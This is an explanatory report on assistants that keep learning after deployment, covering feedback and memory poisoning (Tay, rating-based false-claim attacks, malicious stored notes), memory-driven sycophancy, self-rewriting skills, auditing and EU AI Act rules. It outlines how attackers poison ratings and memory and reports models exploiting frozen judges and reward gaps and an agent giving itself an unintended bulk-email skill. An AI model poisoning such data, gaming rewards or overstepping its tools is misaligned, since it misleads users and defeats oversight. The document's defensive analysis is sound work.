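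However, replay preserves bad lessons as well as good ones. Kongsilp's loop replayed only recent material, so the lives that collapsed kept training on their own failures. Replaying checked examples, balanced across different kinds of task, might have worked better, but Kongsilp didn't test this. A team also has to look beyond the average score to see whether replay is working. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) notes that a stable average can hide a large loss on individual examples.

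### Keeping an old version for comparison

If a company compares each version only with the one before, it can miss a slow decline. Cursor's fastest pace amounts to 144 updates a month. If each made the assistant 0.1% worse, no ordinary A/B test would detect a single update's effect, but after a month the assistant would be about 13% worse. The company could detect the decline by continuing to serve the old version to a small random group of users. Amazon did something similar when it left 2% of eligible Alexa requests unchanged.

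The old version will eventually fall behind for ordinary reasons, such as lacking information about a new song or software library, so the company has to replace it from time to time. The comparison also needs a reliable measure. In the refund example, a comparison based on users' thanks would favour the newer version every day.

A fixed test with known answers avoids that problem. Shafayat and colleagues found that setting aside 1% of one dataset, about 174 maths problems, was enough to show when accuracy had peaked and training should stop. An assistant's vendor would need people to check the answers and update the test as products and policies change.

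A frozen judge also needs updating. In *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025), a model learned to exploit a frozen judge, earning higher rewards without really improving. Retraining the judge on the model's newer answers greatly reduced the problem, and adding a small amount of real data late in training helped further. Freezing a judge stops the assistant's training from changing it directly, but someone still has to check its verdicts against real outcomes as the assistant's behaviour changes.

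## Can outsiders steer an assistant that learns from feedback?

In feedback poisoning, someone with an ordinary account deliberately misleads the assistant through conversations and ratings, changing the answers other people get. The attacker knows the answer is bad, unlike a user who gives an honest thumbs-up to flattery. The simulated shoppers who thanked Kongsilp's assistant for buying nothing weren't attackers either, since they were only being polite. Feedback poisoning also differs from what Microsoft calls memory poisoning, in which an outsider plants instructions or false facts in an assistant's stored notes.

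*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why people have considered ratings safe to train on, and reports experiments that cast doubt on all of them. The first is that one dishonest user should have little influence among many honest ones. The second is that earlier research suggested that training on preferences changes a model's tone and style more than its knowledge. The third is that users can rate only what the assistant has written, so they can't dictate the text it learns from.

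### Tay

The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American, which Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Microsoft told people on Tay's website that it would get smarter the more they chatted with it, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Tay soon began posting racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline in less than 16 hours. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, wrote in an apology that the company had built in filters, run user studies and stress-tested Tay before the release, as quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025).

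Some of those messages required no learning, because Tay had a "repeat after me" command that made it post whatever a user typed, including slurs.

The evidence that Tay also learned from its attackers is weaker. PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces records from the public MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, claims that the abuse skewed Tay's data and that Tay later used such language unprompted with innocent users. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay began by parroting users and later generated its own offensive messages. But a Microsoft spokesperson quoted by eWeek blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", and Lee blamed a "vulnerability". Either phrase could describe the repeat command alone. Microsoft clearly meant Tay to learn from the public, but these accounts don't establish how much of the offensive language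 it had learned.

Tay's attackers also wanted attention, and anyone could see the result. But someone who wanted an assistant to repeat a false claim about a company would try to go unnoticed.

### Planting false claims with ratings

Hilel and colleagues tested this quieter kind of attack in a paper first posted in July 2025. They used two open models, each with 7 billion parameters, and a simulated attacker who could only write prompts and rate the answers. The attacker had to get the model to produce a false statement, and then rated it favourably.

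The main experiments used a training method called KTO, which learns from answers marked good or bad. For an answer y to a prompt x, it calculates:

r = log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives that answer, and π₀ is the probability that a fixed copy of the original model does. Training raises r for answers with a thumbs-up and lowers it for answers with a thumbs-down, whether or not the answers are true.

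The researchers trained the model on a mix of the attacker's examples and ordinary ones. They then measured whether it assigned a higher probability to a false or insecure answer or to a normal one. For comparison, they tested an attacker who could write training examples directly, which no ordinary user can do.

| Attacker's access | What the attacker planted | Poisoned examples | Bad answer preferred, before and after |
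|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Facts about invented animals | 10% of 2,000 | 5% → 97% |
| Prompts and ratings | Facts about invented animals | 10% of 2,000 | 5% → 51% or 65%, in two versions of the attack |
| Prompts and ratings | False financial news | 10% of 2,000 | 34% → 80.7% |
| Prompts and ratings | Insecure code | 40% of 5,000 | 0–3% → 53% |

The false news included an emergency interest-rate rise by the Federal Reserve and a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index. The insecure code switched off a check that protects data sent to a website. Scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, going from 63.2% to 62.9%, for example, with direct access to the training data.

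Asking the model to choose between two answers makes the attack look stronger than it might be in conversation. On the invented animals, 51% is about what a model would score by choosing at random, although the original model had almost always rejected the false statement. When the researchers asked open questions instead, the false facts mostly did not appear, and the success rate was 16% even with half the training data poisoned. The attack also worked much less well with DPO, another common way to train on preferences, succeeding in only 11% and 5% of cases.

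### Why honest ratings may not drown out the attack

Adding honest feedback weakened the attack only modestly. When the data contained 1,000 poisoned examples about the financial news and 2,000 ordinary ones, the model preferred the false headline 85% of the time. With 10,000 ordinary examples, it still preferred the false headline 73% of the time, even though the poisoned share of the data had fallen from a third to about 9%.

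A likely reason is that the ordinary examples were about other subjects, so they didn't contradict the false headlines. Suppose the invented electronics shop trains its assistant on 10,000 ratings a month, and someone uses 20 accounts to approve 200 answers claiming that a certain charger overheats. Those approvals are only 2% of all ratings, but if honest customers rated 50 answers about that charger, the attacker supplied 80% of the ratings about it.

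Honest users also can't vote against an error they don't notice. A planted rewrite that made Alexa play the wrong song would quickly draw complaints, but a customer who reads falsely that a charger overheats has no immediate reason to object.

These results don't show that an outsider could do the same to ChatGPT. Hilel and colleagues didn't alter any production assistant, and they acknowledge that vendors may already filter out such feedback. Combining ratings with other reward signals, as OpenAI does, would also weaken the attack if one of those signals penalised false claims. The ordinary examples made the attack easier because they came from a dataset that the main model had already learned from, so the attacker supplied most of what was new. And 9% is a large share of a popular service's feedback. If an attack needed the same share of a million ratings, someone would have to submit about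 90,000.

### When users can submit corrections

An attacker needs far fewer examples if the system learns from users' corrections, because the attacker then writes the text it trains on. In *FDI*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) built local versions of two code-generation systems, one of which trained on corrected code. With 9 malicious samples out of 85,082 in that system, the small model produced the planted text in 21% to 69% of attempts when a request contained the attacker's trigger. In a separate test, the effect of attacks this size disappeared within four updates on clean data, but returned if the attacker repeated them.

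The other system showed the model earlier users' corrections as examples, without changing its weights. It accepted 88 of the 94 malicious corrections. The attacks then succeeded on between 0.6% and 8.8% of test requests, depending on the planted instruction and the search method. An assistant that reuses strangers' submissions can therefore be attacked even if its weights stay fixed.

### Attempts on real systems

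Neither Hilel and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues describe a real case in which dishonest ratings changed a commercial assistant built on a large language model. This is only mildly reassuring, because a vendor might not notice a successful attack, or might notice it and not publish it.

People have tried to poison other systems that learn from users. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes how spammers reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say that any of them succeeded, but the attempts show that attackers will put in the effort when they can profit.

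Attackers have also targeted shared data without using ratings. In a 2020 case in PromptRiskDB, someone submitted many altered copies of one ransomware program to a virus-sharing platform. Some copies couldn't run, but they were still classified as the same ransomware.

### Limiting accounts and groups

Bursztein recommends limiting how much each user can contribute to the training data. If the electronics shop counted at most two ratings per account on each subject, the attacker's 20 accounts would supply 40 of the 90 ratings about the charger, or 44% instead of 80%. The attacker would need 100 accounts to supply 200 ratings again.

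A softer version gives each further rating from the same account less weight. For example, the first rating might count fully, the second half, the third a third, and so on. A hundred ratings from one account would then count for about 5.2, while one rating from each of a hundred accounts would still count for 100. Both methods therefore encourage attackers to get more accounts. Bursztein says such limits are a major cause of the black market in accounts and internet addresses.

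The price of accounts may be too low to stop an attack. Sun and colleagues estimate that their attack on a system that learns from corrections would need about ten accounts for every 100,000 users who share data, if all accounts gave equal amounts of feedback. At $100 a year each, ten accounts would cost $1,000 a year. An attack through ratings alone would probably need many more accounts.

A vendor can also discount ratings that look coordinated, for example when a group of new accounts approves the same unusual claim on the same day. But honest feedback can arrive in bursts too. If a release breaks the refund tool, hundreds of customers may click thumbs-down within an hour, and a filter that ignored them would hide a real fault. The vendor could exclude such ratings from training but still show them to reviewers.

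Sun and colleagues suggest giving more weight to feedback from trusted users, such as those with verified accounts, and looking for feedback that differs from theirs. A determined attacker could buy or borrow those accounts. The method would also favour established customers over new ones, whose complaints may be different but equally valid.

### Checking the content

Even feedback from a trusted account can contain a false claim, so vendors also need to check the content of feedback before training the model on it. Some checks are easy. Vendors can compare a claim about interest rates with the Federal Reserve's published decisions, and security software can flag many known flaws in code.

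Other claims are hard to check because no source is readily available. A vendor could exclude every answer it can't verify, but it would lose many correct answers about obscure subjects. Fact-checking also does little to catch an answer that recommends one product over another without stating anything false.

Another option is to hold back unusual clusters of feedback, such as hundreds of approved answers about a subject that users seldom mention. Automatic detection of poisoned samples has worked poorly so far. Sun and colleagues tested three methods on data in which 1% of the samples were malicious. Two of the methods flagged clean samples about as often as malicious ones. The third found at most 55% of the inserted text, and only about 0.1% of what it flagged was malicious. On clean data, two of the three would have discarded 35% and 46% of the feedback. These methods look for technical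 signs of tampering, so a simpler search for sudden interest in an obscure subject might still work.

Bursztein also advises companies to compare each new model with the old one on the same traffic, and to require it to pass a fixed set of test cases. These checks can catch broad damage but are less likely to catch one planted claim. General scores barely changed in the experiments by Hilel and colleagues, which suggests that such a claim could go unnoticed. If users seldom ask about the affected subject, the comparison may include no questions about it.

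### What human curation can catch

With human curation, a person has to approve an example before the model learns from it. This would stop crude attacks like the one on Tay, since a reviewer would easily spot a racist slur. It also makes subtler attacks harder, because a false answer must look believable to a reviewer who may be reading carefully.

A reviewer can still miss a plausible falsehood, because a polite question, a confident answer and a thumbs-up also appear in good examples. An answer about a charger, for instance, might be true, and checking it could take longer than reading the whole conversation. In code, the flaw may be a single setting that a reviewer without security training would not notice.

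Reading only a sample of the training examples is a poor defence against small attacks. If 9 of 85,082 examples are malicious, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one. Reading all 85,082 would take thousands of hours.

Periodic training on ratings is therefore also vulnerable, even if people approve every release. A slower schedule gives staff more time to investigate, but it also lets an attacker submit more dishonest ratings before the next update. Frequent updates let an attacker learn sooner whether an attempt worked and adjust the next one, but each new batch of honest feedback may weaken what the attacker planted, as it did in the smallest attacks by Sun and colleagues.

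Vendors can avoid most of this risk by using ratings only to choose which logs people read. An attacker could still waste reviewers' time with false complaints. But to change what the assistant tells other users, the attacker would have to persuade a reviewer to put a false claim into an article or a prompt. At the electronics shop, the reviewer could check the claim with the charger's manufacturer before changing anything.

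## Can stored memory let an assistant adapt without retraining?

Someone who tells a workplace assistant to give shorter answers usually wants shorter answers next week too. A vendor can arrange this without training the model, by saving the preference as text. The process has four steps:

1. Software, often a language model, selects a preference or fact from a conversation. The user can also ask the assistant to remember something.
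2. The software writes a short note, such as "prefers short answers".
3. When the user returns, the system retrieves the notes, either all of them or only those that a search finds relevant.
4. It adds them to the model's input, together with the new request.

The model's weights stay the same, but the model responds to the stored notes and the request together. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that many assistants include every note instead of searching for the relevant ones.

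Vendors also differ in how they write and keep notes. Oracle generates them at regular intervals through the day and keeps a separate set for each agent a user talks to. Salesforce's *Agentic Memory* gives each preference a confidence score from 0 to 1. Inferred preferences can score at most 0.75, and preferences lose relevance over time unless they are reinforced.

Memory works well when a request depends on something the user said before. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models 100 requests of this kind, along with the stored notes. The median model failed to use all the relevant notes in 16.5% of cases, while Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 2%.

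The effect of saved text depends on whose conversations it enters:

| Text | Whose answers it changes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | One user's | Until the system drops older messages |
| Notes about one user | One user's | Until someone deletes them or they expire |
| Shared instructions, or "skills" | Those of everyone who uses them | Until a person or program replaces them |

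A skill is a reusable set of instructions for a kind of task, such as handling a refund. Optimizely's *Memory overview* also distinguishes skills from memory, which holds facts about a user.

### What Moveworks and the main assistants offer

Moveworks' assistant adapts to a user only for a limited number of turns, and the company apparently hasn't released its planned store of preferences. As of November 2026, Moveworks' *What Goes Into a Turn* still says the assistant has no long-term memory of past conversations. By default, the model's input includes messages from the last 24 hours, and administrators can change that period. Moveworks' *Context Window Management* adds that the most recent conversation stays in the input even if it lasts several days.

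Consumer assistants keep much more. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists saved memories, past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail among possible sources. A newer version of the feature continually updates a broad summary of the user. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced that Claude would save notes during a chat rather than after it. The feature is on by default for individual users. Microsoft (2025) announced that its 365 Copilot would use chat history to personalise answers, and later scheduled general release for mid-September 2026.

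A vendor can combine memory with log review. Upheal's assistant for therapists automatically saves workflow preferences and recurring topics, and users can edit them. Woodin explains that staff separately track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and review problems.

### Can users read, correct and delete everything?

In principle, stored notes are much easier to control than a model's weights. A user can read a note and correct or delete it, and the note needn't affect anyone else. Current products offer these advantages to different degrees.

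Anthropic says everything Claude remembers appears in a list of short files that the user can read, edit or delete. However, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, employees can't view or delete their existing notes while their company has memory turned off, and Claude can use those notes again if the company turns it back on.

OpenAI doesn't promise that ChatGPT's memory summary is complete. The summary may leave out details that the assistant can still use, so a user who doesn't find a fact there can't be sure that ChatGPT has forgotten it. A list of sources may appear below an answer, but it may not show everything that shaped the answer.

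Correcting a note is usually simple. An edit to one of Claude's files applies to every later conversation. In ChatGPT, users can type a correction. The option "Don't mention this again" makes the assistant less likely to bring something up but doesn't delete the source.

Deletion takes more work because, with both assistants, deleting a chat can leave behind a note that came from it. To remove a fact from ChatGPT, the user has to delete the saved memory and the original chat, then remove the fact from any files or connected apps that contain it. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. This is still far easier than removing a fact from a model's weights, but the fact may also be in the weights if the vendor has trained on the notes. OpenAI may train on them for personal accounts when the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on.

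Notes about one user don't normally enter other people's conversations, so they avoid the leaks between colleagues that Moveworks fears training could cause. But they can be used in places where the user doesn't want them. By default, Claude can use a note from one project in chats outside it. Salesforce lets every agent in a customer's "data space" use the same notes about a person. Employers may also have some access. Anthropic says a company's owners can't view or edit individual employees' notes, but it includes the notes in exports of conversation history.

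Vendors can reduce these risks by storing less. Claude doesn't save notes on subjects such as health, religion or politics unless the user opts in. It never saves government ID numbers or criminal history, even if the user asks.

### Notes that make assistants agree

OpenAI gave no figures when it said that memory had sometimes made ChatGPT more sycophantic. Experiments have since produced large effects under artificial conditions.

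In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) took 598 questions about science, medicine and morals and, for each, generated a conversation in which a user expressed a mistaken view. They then asked a model the question, giving it either the whole conversation or notes that one of three memory products had made from it. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's mistaken answer on questions it had answered correctly without context.

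| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine | Morals |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was similarly vulnerable on the moral questions, where its rate rose from 1.6% with the whole conversation to 40.2% with Mem0. Mem0's notes for these questions averaged 47 tokens, so a sentence or two was often enough to change the answer.

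Bensal and colleagues mainly blame the step that writes the notes, because it can keep the user's claim and leave out the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the rate on the moral questions was similar whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or challenged it (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% if the user accepted the correction.

How the system presents the notes also matters. In a further test on the moral questions, the rate was 31.2% with ordinary notes. It fell to 21.4% when the researchers replaced the notes with the whole conversation but still introduced it as memory, and to 20.0% when they kept the notes but presented them as earlier chat. A model may give too much weight to anything labelled as a fact about the user.

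That deference helps when the user is right. With accurate notes from Mem0 or MemOS, models corrected their answers to about 87% of the moral questions they had first gotten wrong.

The researchers tried several remedies on Mem0. A warning that notes might contain opinions or misconceptions reduced the rate on moral questions from 41.0% to 26.5%, but slightly lowered accuracy on a separate recall test. Replacing the notes with a summary of both sides of the conversation reduced the rate to 12.8% and slightly improved recall. But the summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old, so they might become contradictory after months of use.

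All these conversations were synthetic, and the study didn't test the memory features built into ChatGPT or Claude. It shows that notes can make an assistant more sycophantic than the conversation they came from does, but not how often this happens to real users.

Pulipaka and colleagues report even higher failure rates. They gave each of 18 models between 4 and 16 notes about an invented user, followed by a request. The median failure rate was 97.8% on tests in which the model should have ignored the user's beliefs, and 53% on tests in which notes about one part of the user's life, such as education, could distort an answer about another, such as health.

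The researchers consider the tests of users' beliefs close to real use, and the tests of irrelevant notes realistic but deliberately difficult. Neither figure estimates how often ordinary answers go wrong, because the researchers searched for combinations of notes and requests that made models fail, and they counted a test as failed if any of three answers was bad. If failures were independent, a model that gave a bad answer 22% of the time would fail 53% of such tests. Still, the notes did cause much of the problem, since failures involving irrelevant notes became 2 to 12 times less common when the researchers swapped notes between tests.

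A stricter search can keep harmful notes out, but it also loses useful ones. When Pulipaka and colleagues required notes to be much more similar to the request, average failures changed as follows:

| Type of failure | No similarity requirement | Strict requirement |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant note distorts the answer | 50% | 0% |
| The model defers to the user's beliefs | 88% | 14% |
| The model doesn't fully use helpful notes | 20% | 97% |

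The strict setting came close to switching memory off. Having another model choose the notes was less drastic and reduced distortion by irrelevant notes from 50% to 31%, but failures to use helpful notes rose from 19% to 27%. It hardly affected sycophancy, perhaps because a user's mistaken belief about a subject is relevant to a question on that subject.

### False and malicious notes

An attacker may be able to plant a false note without using the victim's account, because assistants can also save material from tools and other AI agents. In *MemPoison* (2026), ten agents completed 91% to 97% of tasks correctly with clean memory. When their memory contained malicious notes, 55% to 67% of their responses shifted toward what the attacker wanted. Notes that arrived through tools or other agents did more damage than those that came from users' messages.

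*Hidden in Memory* (2026) measured the whole attack, from storing a false note to its effect on a later request. When the request was related to the note, the attack changed the assistant's answers in 41% to 74% of cases, depending on the model, and its actions in 3% to 66%. On unrelated requests, it succeeded at most 5% of the time. The most effective notes resembled ordinary preferences or work requirements, so a user could easily overlook one while reading the list of stored notes.

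Legitimate notes already in memory offer some protection against malicious ones. *MemoryDojo* (2026) found that attacks still worked but became less effective once a system had a history of ordinary conversations. The malicious notes then competed with more legitimate ones for retrieval. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), a Llama-based agent with correct notes already in memory still stored about 99% of the malicious ones. The agent almost never acted on them when it retrieved three notes per request, but the attack succeeded more often when the agent retrieved ten. New users, who have few notes, may therefore be at greater risk.

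### Shared skills that update themselves

A false note about one user mostly harms that user, whereas a bad rule in a shared skill affects every user. Automatically rewriting a shared skill in response to users' reactions, without human approval, is an automatic feedback loop even though the model's weights stay fixed. Alexa's table of rewrites worked on the same principle.

Some products already do something close to this. Microsoft's *Memory & Knowledge* describes an agent for handling technical incidents that learns from every conversation without manual training. The agent retrieves steps that resolved similar past incidents. If a server recovered by coincidence after someone restarted it, such an agent might recommend a restart in the next similar incident.

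Zhao and Jiang show how a written skill can improve from feedback. Their skill predicts how customers will react to ByteDance's sales assistant. They chose prediction because they could check it against old logs. They couldn't use those logs to test new rules for answering customers, since customers might have reacted differently to new answers.

A model studied the skill's wrong predictions and proposed small edits to its text. Software kept an edit only if it improved accuracy on conversations set aside for testing. The final skill was right more than 75% of the time. One of its rules was not to treat a successful tool call as proof that the customer had adopted the result. Another was to include something concrete in advice to adjust a setting, such as a value or a time to check again.

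A company could turn these rules into instructions for the assistant. If software did this automatically, customers' reactions would change the answers later customers received. Zhao and Jiang didn't test this step, and they say people should still check the resulting answers or test them in a live trial.

An accuracy of 75% is a weak basis for removing that check. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 new answers, of which 900 solve the customer's problem, and the skill correctly judges 75% of the good answers and 75% of the bad ones. It would flag 75 of the 100 bad answers but also 225 of the 900 good ones, so three-quarters of the flagged answers would be good. Zhao and Jiang also warn that an assistant optimised to satisfy the predictor might learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes.

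Agents that write their own skills have a similar problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that an agent with flawed tests may save a faulty skill and then build others on it. It also gives the example of a customer-service agent that writes itself a bulk-email skill its designers never intended it to have. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) also points out that none of this requires an attacker.

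Vendors can keep much of the benefit by having software propose changes to shared skills and a person approve them. Reviewing these proposals is more practical than reviewing a change to a model's weights, because a proposal may be only a sentence long. If the invented electronics shop's software proposed telling customers a refund was on its way before the payment system had confirmed it, a reviewer could reject the rule in seconds.

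## Which approach is easier to audit, and what does the law require?

An audit is an examination of what an assistant did and why, preferably by someone who took no part in the decisions. A one-sentence change to a shared skill is easy to look up a year later. Updates that adjust all of a model's weights are harder to audit, as are faults that arise when several parts of an assistant change at about the same time.

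### What an auditor has to find out

Suppose a customer of the invented electronics shop complains in June that the assistant promised her 30 days to return a laptop in March. An auditor would have to establish:

- which version of the assistant answered her;
- what had changed since the previous version;
- why the shop made the change;
- who approved it, or which automatic test let it through;
- which tests the version passed, and with what scores;
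- whether the shop can restore that version.

A "version" has to cover every part of the assistant that can change. The shop would need these records:

| Part | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | The checkpoint and any settings that affect its answers |
| System prompt and shared skills | The full text, with the date, author and reason for each edit |
| Knowledge base | Each article's history, and the passages the search returned for this answer |
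| Tools | The version of the code, the call and the result |
| Memory | The notes in the model's input at the time |
| Training | The starting checkpoint, the data and the reward |
| Release | Test scores, pass marks, the approver, any objections, and which users received the version |

Some of these records contain personal data, so the shop may have to delete them before an auditor asks for them. The shop can keep the history of its prompts and code indefinitely, but it may not be able to keep the customer's stored notes as long.

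*Record-keeping*, aai-institute's guide to complying with the European Union's AI Act, suggests giving every dataset and training run a unique identifier. An engineer can then trace a model back to the data used to train it.

An update to one AI system can also affect another that nobody has changed. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis from a European think tank, gives the example of a hospital that links AI systems from several vendors. One vendor makes its estimates of surgical risk more accurate for elderly patients. A second system uses those estimates to set how readily it raises an alarm after surgery. It may now perform worse because it was designed around the old estimates. An auditor who looked only at the second system's history would find no change.

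### Five releases a year or 1,750

At Cursor's fastest pace of one checkpoint every five hours, Composer could have about 1,750 versions a year. OpenAI reported five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If a person took two hours to approve each release, Cursor would need about 3,500 hours of review a year, and OpenAI would need 10.

Cursor could probably afford this, since 3,500 hours is roughly two full-time jobs. Scheduling would be harder, because reviewers would have to cover almost ten hours a day between them, including nights and weekends. If training waited for each approval, the cycle would take seven hours instead of five, and releases would fall to about 1,250 a year. If training didn't wait, it would use reactions to an older version. Jackson and colleagues say this makes training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

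It is also unclear what a reviewer could learn about new weights in two hours, since people can only look at test scores and try the new checkpoint on some requests. OpenAI could instead divide the same 3,500 hours among its five updates. Each would get 700 hours, enough for a team to investigate a tester's vague feeling that something is wrong.

However, when releases are infrequent, each one contains more changes. OpenAI often tests many minor adjustments separately and then combines them in one model. If the combined model behaves badly, as it did in April 2025, an auditor may know which release caused the problem but not which adjustment. With a feedback loop that makes small, frequent updates, the auditor can narrow the search to a few hours of training, provided the fault appears suddenly.

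### Changes that escape the record

The count of five GPT-4o updates leaves out changes to the system prompt, such as the one OpenAI made before its rollback. A company can have a strict approval process for new models and still let an employee change every user's answers by editing the system prompt. Changes to search settings, tools and knowledge articles can also go unrecorded.

Users and customers may know even less than the company. OpenAI didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later admitted that it had included too little about the changes in its release notes. A business that noticed different answers that week would have had trouble telling whether the cause was the model, its own settings or chance.

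Human approval can also become a formality. A manager's name on a release shows who was responsible, but not whether the manager examined anything. The record is more useful if it includes what the approver tried, which objections staff raised and why the approver overruled them. If someone has approved 200 releases in a row, each within a minute, an auditor should treat those approvals as almost no evidence of review.

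A decision by people can leave evidence of the reasons for it, which an automatic test doesn't. OpenAI could explain within days why it had launched the April update despite its testers' doubts. An automatic test that a version must pass before release would have recorded only the scores.

### Drift that passes every test

An automatic loop can keep a more complete record than people usually do. Software can save every checkpoint with its training data, test scores and release time, without relying on anyone to remember to record them. Fixed tests also apply the same standard every time, but they detect only the faults that someone thought to test for.

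People still choose the loop's reward, tests and pass marks. Cursor, for example, twice changed how it rewarded Composer after the model had learned to exploit a gap in the reward. An auditor could learn more from the history of those choices than from hundreds of nearly identical release records.

Gates can also miss gradual decline. Suppose the electronics shop runs a loop that releases a checkpoint every five hours, and a gate blocks any checkpoint that scores more than 1 percentage point below the previous one on a fixed test. The assistant starts at 90%, and each update lowers its score by 0.05 points, so the gate blocks none of them.

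| Update | Time since the start | Score | Below the previous version | Below the original version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 hours | 89.95% | 0.05 points | 0.05 points |
| 20 | 4 days | 89.00% | 0.05 points | 1.00 point |
| 21 | 4 days | 88.95% | 0.05 points | 1.05 points |
| 144 | 30 days | 82.80% | 0.05 points | 7.20 points |

Every checkpoint passes, although the assistant has lost more than 7 points in a month. A second gate that compared each checkpoint with the original version would have blocked update 21.

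Random variation makes the individual steps even harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 0.05 points, the shop would have to test each version on about 5.6 million separate questions, while about 350 would be enough to detect the month's total decline. The original version is a useful baseline only if people have examined it carefully. If the shop resets this baseline whenever a checkpoint passes, it will again be comparing each version with the one before it.

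China uses a fixed baseline for medical devices. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (2026) explains that when a manufacturer retrains a device on new data, it must compare the result with the version it last registered. If the difference in performance is statistically significant, the manufacturer must submit the change to the regulator. Otherwise, it can manage the change itself.

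This rule works only if the test is large enough. If the old version gets 90 cases right out of 100 and the new one gets 83 right out of another 100, the difference isn't statistically significant. The manufacturer could treat a real decline as a minor change because it had tested too few cases to confirm the decline.

### Which assistants the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act has a rule specifically about feedback loops, but it applies only to "high-risk" systems. These are systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and some uses in education, and AI in certain products that already need safety approval under the laws in Annex I, including many medical devices. The rule would therefore cover an assistant that ranks job applicants, but generally not one that plays songs, edits code or answers questions about returns.

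A company that uses a general assistant to build a tool for filtering CVs takes on the legal duties of a high-risk system's provider, as CERRE explains. It isn't clear whether the same applies if personnel staff choose candidates themselves and use the company's ordinary assistant to summarise or compare CVs. CERRE warns that a low threshold for these duties could turn many ordinary users into providers. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series that includes this analysis, and companies like these would benefit from a high threshold, although CERRE says its research is independent.

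The main requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026:

| High-risk system | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

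The postponed sections include the rules that define high-risk systems, as well as Articles 12 and 15. Articles 43 and 72 are outside those sections, but they concern only high-risk systems, so they presumably have little practical effect until the definitions apply.

Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A vendor could therefore avoid the new duties for years by leaving an old hiring assistant unchanged. The regulation doesn't specify whether hundreds of small retraining steps can together count as a significant design change.

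### What the Act requires of a system that keeps learning

Article 15(4) covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and take measures against any feedback loop that remains. *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, from aai-institute, gives the example of a hiring assistant that is biased against one group. If the company retrains it on the resulting hiring decisions, the new version may be even more biased.

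It is unclear whether the wording covers other kinds of feedback loop. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes a feedback loop more broadly, as a model's outputs changing the data it later receives. An assistant that learns to flatter all users equally would fit that description, but a court might not call its answers "biased". Article 15(5) also requires measures to protect high-risk systems against data poisoning, where appropriate.

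The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system (paragraph 4). A conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.

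The article makes an exception for systems that keep learning. A change to such a system isn't a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex 4* requires the documentation to describe these changes and their effect on performance in detail.

An automatic loop is therefore lawful if the provider can say beforehand what it will change. This is fairly easy for a table of rewrites like Alexa's, where the provider can list the permitted kinds of entry. It is much harder for a loop like Composer's, because nobody knows what a model will learn from users' future reactions. A provider might instead specify limits, such as a minimum accuracy for each group of applicants, but the Act doesn't say whether that is detailed enough.

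Planned releases don't escape the question either. CERRE lists several routine changes to a hiring tool whose status is uncertain:

- retraining on the latest 12 months of applications, which may shift performance between demographic groups;
- lowering the score an applicant needs to make the shortlist;
- replacing the underlying language model with a newer version.

In the second case the company changes neither the code nor the training data, so a record of model versions would not show the change. CERRE also notes that providers can choose how broadly to describe their plans in the first assessment. With a broad description, fewer later changes need a new assessment. The European Commission was still preparing guidelines on these questions when CERRE published its analysis in June 2026.

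Under Article 43, providers assess their own systems for Annex III uses other than biometrics. The company that built a hiring assistant may be the only one to judge whether it described the assistant's future learning well enough.

Articles 12 and 72 concern evidence gathered while a system is in use. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications. For most systems the article doesn't list the data to keep, and it doesn't mention recording who approved a change or why, so a vendor could comply and still be unable to answer some of the auditor's questions.

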